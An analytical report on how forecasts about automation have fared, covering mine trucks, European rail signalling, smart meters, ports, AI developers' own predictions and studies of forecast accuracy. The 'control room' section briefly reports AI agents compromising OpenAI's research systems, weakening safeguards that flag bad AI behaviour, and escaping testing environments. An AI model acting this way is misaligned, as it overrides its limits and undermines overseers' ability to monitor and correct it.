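Caterpillar first showed its driverless trucks publicly in 1996, in a video of two working at a Texas quarry. In July 2008 it forecast that driverless trucks, developed with the mining company BHP Billiton, would be in service at mines by 2010, according to IndustryWeek's *Caterpillar and BHP Billiton to Build Robotic Mine Trucks*. In 2010 it had four trucks at its own proving grounds in Arizona, according to E&MJ's *Autonomous Mining* (2014). Three of them went to a BHP mine for a trial the following year. Caterpillar's *Milestone* dates the company's first fleets at working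 mines to 2013.

Caterpillar's forecast was about right on capability, but the launch took about twice as long as predicted, even though the company had a working prototype twelve years before it made the forecast. Adoption took longer still. Caterpillar had six commercial autonomous trucks in 2013 and more than 150 in late 2018, according to its *Cat Autonomous Mining Trucks Haul One Billion Tonnes* (2018). CCE Online News reports 690 at the end of 2024.

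Its Japanese rival Komatsu was earlier. Komatsu (2026) dates its first commercial system to 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class in April 2026, almost 18 years later. Around the start of 2012, Rio Tinto agreed to buy at least 150 driverless trucks from Komatsu "over several years", a timeframe too vague to score. Six years later Rio Tinto had just over 80, according to *Rio Tinto speeds up driverless fleet expansion in Australia*.

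The driverless trucks seem to have been worth the wait. Rio Tinto said that in 2016 each one worked about 1,000 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that its loading and hauling cost 15% less per unit, The Fiscal Times (2017) reported. These are again the buyer's own measurements, but Rio Tinto went on to buy more of the trucks and had 305 by July 2025, which is better evidence that it was satisfied.

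Driverless trucks have spread much faster at surface mines since 2024. Counts by the research firm GlobalData appear in Mining Technology for 2024 and 2025 and in its *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). Subtracting China's trucks from the world total shows where the growth happened.

| Driverless haul trucks | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
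| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

China's fleet of driverless trucks grew almost sevenfold in two years, while the fleet in the rest of the world grew 15% in the first year and 6% in the second. The world total therefore gives the misleading impression, so far, that driverless trucks are taking off in Australia or Chile.

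The count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, some of which may still have drivers. Many of the Chinese trucks are also much smaller than Komatsu's, so the number of trucks overstates China's share of the rock moved. Two Chinese suppliers' own totals add up to about 1,000 more trucks than GlobalData finds in the whole of China. Skillings reports that EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 driverless trucks, and Rollins reports more than 1,900 from its rival CiDi. Exports and later delivery dates could explain part of the gap, and some delivered trucks may not yet be in use.

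The 2025 article in Mining Technology also contained the most overcautious forecast in this section. It forecast close to 5,000 driverless trucks worldwide by the end of 2030, and the industry passed that number within a year. It also forecast that Chinese coal miners would have 500 by 2027, but reported that one Chinese company, China Energy, already had 509, so part of the forecast was apparently out of date when it appeared. A decade of slow growth at Western mines was also a poor guide to growth once Chinese makers entered the market in volume.

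### Europe's common train control

Countries in the European Union use about 30 different signalling systems, so a train that crosses a border may need several sets of equipment. The European Rail Traffic Management System, or ERTMS, is meant to replace them all. Devices on the track store information such as speed limits and gradients, and a computer on the train reads it and checks that the driver stays within the limit. The driver still controls the train, but software can be added to do the driving, as in AutoHaul, which is built on the European standard.

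In 2009 the European Commission, using information from member states, set deadlines for equipping 10,000 km of track with the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) by the end of 2015 and 25,000 km by the end of 2020. The European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017) found that about 4,100 km had ERTMS in late 2016. The Commission was already revising its plan, and in January 2017 it moved many of the deadlines to 2023 and left the rest with only a general deadline of 2030.

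By the end of 2024 railways had installed the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) on 12,400 km, about 10% of the trans-European network, and on 19% of the EU's trains, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026). The deadline for the core network, the most important part, is still the end of 2030. Trackopedia's *ERTMS coordinator sees rollout far behind TEN-T targets* reports that 17% of the core network has ERTMS and that current plans would reach only about half of the target.

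Equipping even half of the additional 28,000 km planned by the end of 2030 looks optimistic. The full plan requires about 4,700 km a year, more than four times the recent pace. Railways equipped about 8,300 km in the eight years after 2016, or roughly 1,000 km a year, and the true pace was probably slower because the 2016 count covered only the main corridors.

Buyers and sellers gave different forecasts at the same conference in April 2026. Speaking for CER, which represents railway companies, Mazzola called the 2030 deadline "unachievable" in *ERTMS Status and Outlook* (2026). UNIFE, the suppliers' trade body, said in *Unlocking the future of ERTMS in Europe* (2026) that less red tape and fewer project-specific requirements would enable Europe to reach its target. Both had a financial interest, since CER's members pay for the equipment that UNIFE's members sell. Judging by the installation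 figures, the railways are clearly right about 2030.

The technology has spread slowly, although it works where railways have installed it. In Spain it lets trains run at 300 to 350 km/h, compared with 200 km/h under the national system. Switzerland used it to cut the trip between Zurich and Bern from 70 minutes to less than an hour.

The auditors attribute the delays mainly to money, because many of the companies that have to pay for the equipment gain little from it, at least at first. The auditors estimated that equipping the main corridors alone could cost up to €80 billion by 2030, while the EU set aside about €4 billion for the whole system between 2007 and 2020. Railways had no deadline for switching off their old signals, so they could put off the expense, and those that did buy ERTMS often had to maintain both systems.

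Coordination is the other difficulty, because the system helps only when both the track and the train have it. With 10% of the track and 19% of the trains equipped, a random train on a random stretch could use it about 2% of the time (0.10 × 0.19). Railways try to match the two, so the real share is higher, but mismatches are common. Poland bought trains that could use ERTMS on only 218 km of its 3,763 km of main corridors. Different versions of the equipment also proved incompatible.

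Rio Tinto avoided most of this by owning both the track and the trains. The auditors point out that railways outside the EU generally install ERTMS on new lines, within one country and for a single company. The number of organisations that have to buy equipment at the same time may predict when an automated railway will arrive better than the maturity of its software does.

### Smart meters and self-healing grids

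Smart meters send gas or electricity readings to the supplier automatically. Great Britain's government set the dates for installing them, and energy suppliers had to do the work. In 2011 the government planned to finish in 2019. It later moved the date to 2020 and then to 2024, before replacing it with yearly installation targets that ran to the end of 2025.

At the end of 2025, 71% of meters were smart or "advanced" (a similar type for businesses), according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* (2026). Suppliers installed 2.8 million in 2025, 5.8% fewer than in 2024. At that rate, installing the remaining 17 million or so would take about six more years, until the end of 2031, and the slippage ratio would be about 2.4. The programme may never reach 100% because households can refuse a meter.

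Some of the work also goes into replacing smart meters with newer ones, which doesn't raise the total. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) was the first of its bulletins to include those replacements.

Installing a smart meter doesn't guarantee automatic readings. Many early models stopped sending readings when a customer changed supplier, because each supplier had its own communications system. At the end of 2025, about one smart meter in ten still wasn't working as intended. In *Smart meter performance*, the regulator Ofgem found large differences between suppliers. In June 2024, 83.7% of British Gas's smart meters were sending readings, compared with 97.4% at E, a smaller supplier. Two years later, British Gas had reached 91.7%. Such large differences suggest that maintenance and local conditions matter as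 well as the meter's design.

Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, found that 36% of people with smart meters say they regularly have to send readings themselves, even though the government's figures imply that only 8% of meters are failing. Part of the gap arises because a home with both a gas and an electricity meter has to send readings if either one fails. If failures were independent, that would affect about 15% of such homes (1 − 0.92²). The rest may come from meters that fail now and then, or from customers who don't trust the automatic readings. Counting only installed meters would overstate the programme's success, and suppliers' data on working meters may overstate it too.

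"Self-healing" electricity grids are harder to judge, because the phrase sets no threshold for success. In these grids, switches along a power line detect a fault, cut off the damaged section and send electricity to other customers by another route. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that such equipment cut the number of customers who lost power in an outage by up to 45% at the utilities using it. Yet over the following decade the average American customer still lost power for about two hours a year, excluding major storms. These findings can both be true if the switches cover only some lines and other equipment is ageing. American statistics usually exclude interruptions of five minutes or less, so a grid can improve its official record by turning long outages into very short ones, which helps customers but by less than the record implies.

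### Container ports

The main claims about port automation concern savings. In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed more than 40 people, including port executives, suppliers of automation equipment and academics, who expected automation to cut a terminal's operating costs by 25 to 55% and raise its productivity by 10 to 35%. McKinsey reported in 2018 that costs had actually fallen by 15 to 35%, and that productivity had fallen by 7 to 15% instead of rising.

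*Container Port Automation* (2021), by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, reached a similar conclusion three years later. It examined whether projects had met their objectives. According to Freight News, it found that automated terminals were no more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's size, location, organisation and specialisation mattered more. The study identified 53 terminals with some automation, which made up about 4% of the world's capacity. Most had automated only the yard where containers wait, and none had fully automated the cranes that unload ships.

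Lloyd's List's *Benefits of terminal automation questioned* adds that the study did find gains at gateway terminals, which serve the surrounding region, if their traffic was steady. This makes sense because an automated terminal has to pay for its equipment whether or not ships arrive, while a conventional one can call in fewer dockers on a quiet day.

Definitions of port automation are also loose. McKinsey described the terminal that Shanghai was about to open in 2017 as "fully automated". Four years later, the International Transport Forum said that no fully automated terminal existed anywhere. A critic using the stricter definition could therefore accept all of a supplier's facts about the Shanghai terminal and still reject the claim that a forecast had come true.

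Newer evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Container Terminal Automation*, part of the online textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*, says that researchers don't yet fully understand the effects of automation. It lists round-the-clock working and fewer labour disputes among the reasons that terminals automate. Ports may therefore have good reasons to automate even if they handle no more containers per hour, but a forecast of higher productivity would still be wrong in that case.

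### Safety approval and labour agreements

Regulatory approval, which defenders of late roadmaps often blame, explains only months of Rio Tinto's delay. The system finished three years behind its second schedule, and approval came about seven months after the first driverless run. Most of the three years went on testing and repairing software. The regulator's requirements may have made the software harder to write, so seven months probably understates the regulator's part in the delay. But Rio Tinto had been working with the state's rail safety office since before its first forecast, so it could have allowed for those requirements.

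Approval can be a bigger obstacle when many projects each need their own. The Austrian Court of Audit's *Swiftly putting a single European rail system on track* (2026) found in July that railways were still waiting for approval of systems they had already converted to ERTMS. A forecast based on installation dates would have counted those systems as finished.

Labour agreements tend to affect how widely automation is adopted more than what it can do. Rio Tinto promised in 2008 that automation would not reduce its workforce, at a time when it needed more drivers to expand. In December 2018 it said it expected no redundancies from AutoHaul the following year. Commitments like these make a new system easier to introduce, but they delay the savings that might have justified buying it.

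The union representing dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. The contract it signed in 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and runs until September 2030. Even if the cranes work well, a supplier's forecast of a fully automated terminal in New York or Houston before then will be wrong unless the union changes its mind.

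## How have AI developers' forecasts about their own systems fared?

AI developers have forecast progress in their own laboratories more accurately than carmakers have forecast progress in their cars. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have met or narrowly missed their dates for what AI would do inside the company. Their forecasts of what it would do elsewhere have come true later than predicted or are too vague to score. By contrast, independent forecasters have often expected too little since 2025.

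The table lists six dated statements. The ratios run from the day of each statement to the latest date it allowed.

| Who and when | What they forecast | Milestone | Due | Position in December 2026 | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | Launch and spread | End of 2025 | Agents on sale in 2025; wide use came later, if at all | Depends on the threshold |
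| Anthropic, 6 March 2025 | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Capability | End of 2027 | Open | |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 10 March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Spread | September 2025 | True at Anthropic between October 2025 and January 2026 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Amodei, same day | AI may write "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | Spread | March 2026 | True at Anthropic by January 2026 | 0.9 |
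| Altman, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | Capability | September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal | 0.9 |
| Altman, October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | Capability | March 2028 | Open | |

### The research intern

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the intern and the researcher as internal goals and said the company might "totally fail", but by publishing them he made them a roadmap. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal.

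In September, OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's earlier announcement did not define the term. It said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips, a detail the September definition leaves out. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

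The evidence fits the definition only loosely. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. The definition allows for human direction, but many readers would expect an intern to finish a day's work alone.

OpenAI published newer estimates in November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises. Without human help, agents completed:

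- 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March
- 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%
- 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems
- 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the increases don't measure the gain in ability alone. This could bias the results in either direction, since researchers will pick easier tasks as they learn what agents do well and harder ones as they come to trust them. The time bands are also estimates.

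OpenAI's claim is fair if "intern" means a helper that needs supervision, but the figures fall well short of a system that reliably does several days of research alone. An independent scorer would have needed a definition in October 2025 to choose between these meanings. The forecast still did far better than Ford's or Lyft's, because a system recognisably like the one promised exists and OpenAI's researchers use it every day. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, though an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

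### Ninety per cent of the code

People still argue about a forecast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code.

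As a forecast for the whole industry, Dario Amodei's prediction was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reports that companies were using more AI-written code by late 2025, but the industry-wide change had not happened. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* puts the AI-written share of code at about 25% at Google in late 2024 and roughly 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025. Google's figure predates the forecast, so it can't count against it. Microsoft's falls inside the forecast period and is about a third of what Amodei expected.

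At Anthropic the forecast came true a little late. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, even after interpreting the forecast charitably as a claim about Anthropic alone. Fortune (2026) reported that by late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, put the share at "pretty much 100%". Cherny had not edited code by hand for more than two months.

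The 90% forecast took between seven and eleven months to come true, rather than the six allowed. The bolder forecast of "essentially all" came true about six weeks early. Amodei hedged that forecast with "may", and Altman hedged the intern goal. Both hedged forecasts came true on time and the firmer one came true late, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

The percentage of code written by AI is also an ambiguous measure. If an engineer who writes 100 lines a day by hand starts having an agent write another 900 lines of tests and one-off scripts, AI writes 90% of the code, but the engineer types as much as before. Another engineer might describe every change in detail, correct the agent's drafts and truthfully report that AI writes 100% of the code. Amodei said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify the design and judge whether it was secure. His forecast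 was about who types the code, so it could come true without replacing any programmers.

The technology blog Daring Fireball set a reminder to revisit Amodei's forecast after a year, "suspecting it would make for a laugh". Its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that he had been wrong only in being too facile.

### Forecasts that AI outran

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, provides the best measure for checking forecasts that were too cautious. It estimates a model's "time horizon", measured by how long tasks take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

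In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026 (2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On the old trend, horizons would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027, so progress took 20 months instead of 33. METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so the comparison is rough, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

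METR's early forecast was deliberately cautious. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that "in under a decade" agents would do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, and that this would hold even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. Twenty months later, the best models were succeeding about half the time on tasks that take a person more than three working days. They don't yet reach that success rate on tasks lasting weeks, but the forecast has more than eight years left.

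Many people expected growth in AI time horizons to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated growth of about ten times a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is the same rate. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

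Specialists underestimated AI progress too. A METR researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that predictions published on 14 January 2026 for the whole year already felt "much too conservative" a month later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting very rapid progress, was similarly surprised in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

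The evidence behind their revision is less solid than the time horizons. METR said it would not be surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up near the bottom of that range would leave the forecasters little to explain. Although METR is independent, it had to rely on Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic made it redact part of the published report, which limited the evidence outsiders could see.

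In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the particular direction of coding. Two years is a large margin on the two-to-four-year forecasts he usually makes. His recollections are also a weaker test than dated statements, because people tend to remember having been right.

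### Benchmarks and ordinary work

A weakness of METR's measure is that it works best for tasks with answers a computer can check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, so models improve fastest where answers are easy to check, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration since 2024 but thought it might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

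In November, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers regularly make similar judgments when they decide which idea deserves a month of effort.

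The laboratories' own figures also look less impressive than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on real tasks with estimates derived from METR's trend. The estimated length of task that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. Naam also thinks the gap is widening. In a separate comparison with the best models available in September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

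The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam estimated METR's horizons from a general index of AI ability, and the estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability is hard to reconcile with METR's own result of at most 27 hours at 50%. But OpenAI's November numbers show a large gap without extrapolation. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

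Some of that tenfold gap is an artefact of measurement. A task doesn't count as an unaided success if a researcher steps in to save time, even if the agent would have finished it alone, and some of the requests may have been impossible. The rest of the gap seems real. Test tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, while a colleague's request may depend on a conversation the agent had no access to. OpenAI's internal rate is the better guide for a company deciding what to delegate, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a number so much less flattering than the benchmark.

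### The dates still open

All the forecasts in the table that have come due were made twelve months ahead or less. The truck company Aurora and the mining group Rio Tinto also began forecasting accurately at about that range, after missing dates they had set further ahead. The AI developers' good record therefore covers only short-range forecasts, and their longer-range ones have not yet come due.

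Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is the most ambitious. In a submission to the US government, Anthropic (2025) defined powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The system would also have to be able to use every computer interface available to a person working remotely, work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

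The company described the timing in several ways in the same week of March 2025:

- The submission told the government that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
- Its opening page stated that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.
- Anthropic's public summary of the submission dropped the hedge and said "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".
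- Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take two, three or "maybe four years", with 70 to 80% confidence.

Readers would have planned for anything from the end of 2026 to early 2029, depending on which version they read. Ford's press release and website differed in the same way in 2016. The summary's date is nearly due, and the submission's is a year away. It is sensible to score each version separately and give the formal submission the most weight, since Anthropic wrote it for officials who might act on it.

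The four abilities also need separate scores. Models are closest on intellectual work with checkable answers. They are some way from working alone for weeks, given that OpenAI's agents finish about a third of day-long research tasks unaided. In Anthropic's wording, "most disciplines" could come to mean the ones with good benchmarks.

OpenAI's next date, March 2028, is similarly ambiguous. Altman promised a "true" automated researcher, but in September 2026 OpenAI described its aim as one that can "work under human supervision" to advance AI and its safety. That could be a modest extension of the intern. Lifland and colleagues use a much harder test: a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They now expect someone to pass it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Forecasters predicting whether OpenAI will meet its date need to specify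 which standard they are using.

People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. The company may also choose to slow down, as it did in July when it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents compromised its research systems. A voluntary pause could delay a milestone past its forecast date even if the technical forecast was sound.

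### Agents outside the laboratories

In January 2025, Altman expected the "first" agents to join the workforce and materially change companies' output. Agents did launch, and by the end of the year Cherny, for one, was writing all his code through one.

Few companies outside the industry had got that far. In August 2025 just over 0% of active users of OpenAI's products at other organisations used Codex, the company's agent, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). By June 2026 the share was about 17%. A forecaster who had dismissed agents in the summer of 2025 would have been badly wrong, but most of this growth came after Altman's year was over. If wide use means half of users, his forecast had not come true 17 months after he made it, a ratio of at least 1.4.

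The 17% counts only people at organisations that already use OpenAI's products, so it is too high as a measure of how widely agents have spread, because it leaves out companies that use no AI. It also leaves out rival agents such as Claude Code, which could make it too low, since some people who don't use Codex may use those instead.

People are asking agents to do more. In a sample of individual Codex users, 25.6% had delegated a task that would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI used a model to estimate those times, and the figure doesn't show whether the agents completed the tasks.

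Adoption inside OpenAI is almost complete. NeuronFeed reports that Codex produces 99.8% of the text employees generate with the company's AI tools each week, and by April 2026 the legal, finance and recruiting departments were using it for most of their output. Text volume exaggerates the contrast with OpenAI's customers, because an agent writes far more than a chatbot does. Even so, OpenAI and its customers use the product very differently, although both had it at the same time.

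### From the laboratory to the control room

AI developers have some advantages over carmakers as forecasters. They can use an agent themselves months before they sell it, and their forecasts about their own engineers depend partly on their own decisions. AT&T had the same advantage when it promised to virtualise its own network. AI developers also don't need to build a fleet. Waymo would need tens of thousands more cars to reach the million daily trips it once described, whereas a new model can reach every customer on the day of its release, if there are enough chips to run it.

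Mistakes also do less harm in coding than in network operations. A programmer can test an agent's code and discard it if it fails, so even a 46% success rate saves time when checking is quick. A telecom operator can't experiment as freely on live customers. An agent that makes 1,000 network changes a night and gets 99% right leaves ten faults for someone to find by morning. It might still make fewer errors than the staff it replaces, since human error during such changes causes most outages, but the operator would need evidence from its own network, because success at coding doesn't show how the agent would perform there.

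According to Axios, OpenAI treats its own use of Codex as an example of what happens when cost, access, training and staff consent are mostly no longer obstacles. Those obstacles caused most of the delays to Europe's train control and Britain's smart meters. Cost alone could hold back many buyers. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, which a railway would pay but OpenAI doesn't. That comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days.

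Safety incidents also have different consequences in infrastructure. After the July compromise, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. A laboratory can stop work for two weeks and lose only time, but a power grid has to keep running while engineers investigate. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging bad AI behaviour, and in November California sued it over at least 80 escapes from testing environments, according to EconoTimes. Infrastructure regulators will want to know how an agent behaves when its instructions conflict with a safety control, which a high completion rate doesn't measure.

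Telecom operators still mostly use agents to recommend actions and leave the decisions to people. If OpenAI produces an automated researcher by March 2028, it could still be years before operators let similar software act alone on their networks.

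## Are interested parties worse forecasters than independent ones?

Suppliers probably forecast worse than outsiders when they give distant dates for their own most ambitious products, but the evidence is weaker than their missed dates make it seem. Missed dates suggest bias only if people with nothing to sell did better on the same question. Few researchers have made that comparison, and independent forecasters have poor records too.

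### Four checks of old forecasts

Several researchers have counted how many old forecasts came true. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analyses about 300 forecasts from a project for the US Department of Defense. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) gives a panel's verdict on a hundred forecasts for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published in 1967.

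*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 423 forecasts on subjects from population to space technology, all made at least ten years ahead.

| Study | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
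| Fye and colleagues | The event came within 30% of the forecast horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond that |
| Albright | Eight judges' average rating was "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | The technology had passed its tests, was on sale or was in trial use by 2020 | Average score of 76% |
| Mullins | Same rule as Fye and colleagues | About 36% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring rules. Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast succeeds if the event happens between years seven and thirteen (a slippage ratio of 0.7 to 1.3). Kott and Perconti accepted any arrival by 2020 and scored only capability, because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment in quantity. A technology that a 1995 forecast promised for 2020, and that appeared in 2005, would pass their test but fail the 30% rule because it came too early.

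Using the same rule, Mullins, who also worked on the 2013 paper, found that 37% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded, compared with the earlier 14%. One possible reason is that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the 2018 study, picked documents partly for their analytical rigour. Whether a supplier's ten-year forecast looks ordinary or bad could therefore depend on which base rate is used.

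None of the four studies recorded whether the forecaster had something to sell. Fye and colleagues coded nine attributes of each forecast, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists the other seven:

- the technology's area, maturity and complexity
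- the type of prediction
- the region the forecast came from and the region it was about
- the type of publication

Publication type comes closest to identifying a forecast's source, but it is a poor measure of commercial interest. In Mullins's study, the category for industry organisations includes RAND, an American research institute, and the Club of Rome, known for warning about the limits of economic growth, although neither was selling what it forecast.

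A real difference can also fail to reach statistical significance. Suppose 60 of 310 forecasts came from suppliers and the typical success rate was 35%. Chance could produce a gap between suppliers and others of about 13 percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

### Independent forecasters are overconfident too

Kahn and Wiener had no financial interest in human hibernation, but they listed it among a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. The panel rated it among the worst forecasts and "pervasive business use of computers" among the best. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the list. Only about 45% came true, and Muehlhauser (2016) concludes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that they were hugely overconfident.

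He also cautions that many of the forecasts were vague, and that the book says elsewhere it is not trying to predict the future. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so it is hard to know how difficult they were to forecast. The lack of comparison forecasts also makes suppliers' records hard to interpret.

Other outsiders have also done badly. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* describes the forecasts of breakthrough technologies in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* as poor. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) went back to a study of the future of medical devices after five years. They found that the experts had wrongly expected some technologies and missed others, and they blame the experts' motives and habits of thought.

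In Mullins's data, NASA's forecasts succeeded more often than those from RAND's 1964 survey of experts, even though NASA was an interested party. It gains if politicians believe its forecasts of space technology, because they fund it. Of the 65 forecasts that Mullins checked from two NASA documents of the 1970s, 34 (52%) succeeded, compared with about one in six for RAND's survey.

The difference may have little to do with who was forecasting. NASA's more successful document extended numerical trends, while RAND collected opinions. NASA could also help its own forecasts come true by paying for the work, as AT&T did when it virtualised its network. Some of RAND's forecasts were also hard to score. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

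Mullins estimates that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time under the 30% rule, and concludes that every method did better. But expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time. The statistical test could not show that expert opinion was worse than guessing, which does not establish that it was better.

Mullins found that forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early, and so did Fye and colleagues. If that were true of forecasts in general, the suppliers' habit of predicting dates that are too early would stand out. However, Mullins could measure the timing error only for the 236 events, out of 423, that had happened. Most of the other 187 had not occurred by the time of the check, so leaving them out makes the whole set look less optimistic than it was. The 2013 result from Fye and colleagues probably has the same weakness.

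Another reason outsiders' published dates probably lean early is that people who think a technology is impossible, or a century away, seldom publish a date for it. If ten experts consider a machine and only the four most hopeful name a year, the average published date will be too early even if none of them has a stake in it. A supplier's optimism should be compared with this early lean, not with perfect accuracy.

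### Some technologies are easier to forecast

Forecasts about computing have done much better than forecasts about physical machines. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications succeeded, while no other field did better than 50%. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those that act on the physical world. Sensors scored 95% and direct-fire weapons 50%. According to Kott and Perconti, Albright attributed computing's success to steady trends in cost and performance that already existed in 1967 and that forecasters could extend.

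Suppliers' records are hard to compare because AI developers forecast software, while carmakers and railway companies forecast heavy machines that share space with people. The developers' better record could be due to this difference, the short periods their forecasts cover or greater honesty, and the records alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

Fye and colleagues observed that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Their finding doesn't fit well with the record of driverless car forecasts. The difference may be that forecasters in their sample were predicting what a machine could do, which even the carmakers got roughly right, rather than how many people would use it.

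They also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Suppliers are experts on their own technology, so if they forecast like other experts, they will tend to be right that a product is coming but wrong about the year, even without a commercial motive.

### Where optimism was not optimistic enough

Energy forecasts show the danger of discounting every optimistic prediction. In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts were experts' estimates, and others came from models that extended past trends. The models assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage, either each year or each time cumulative production doubles.

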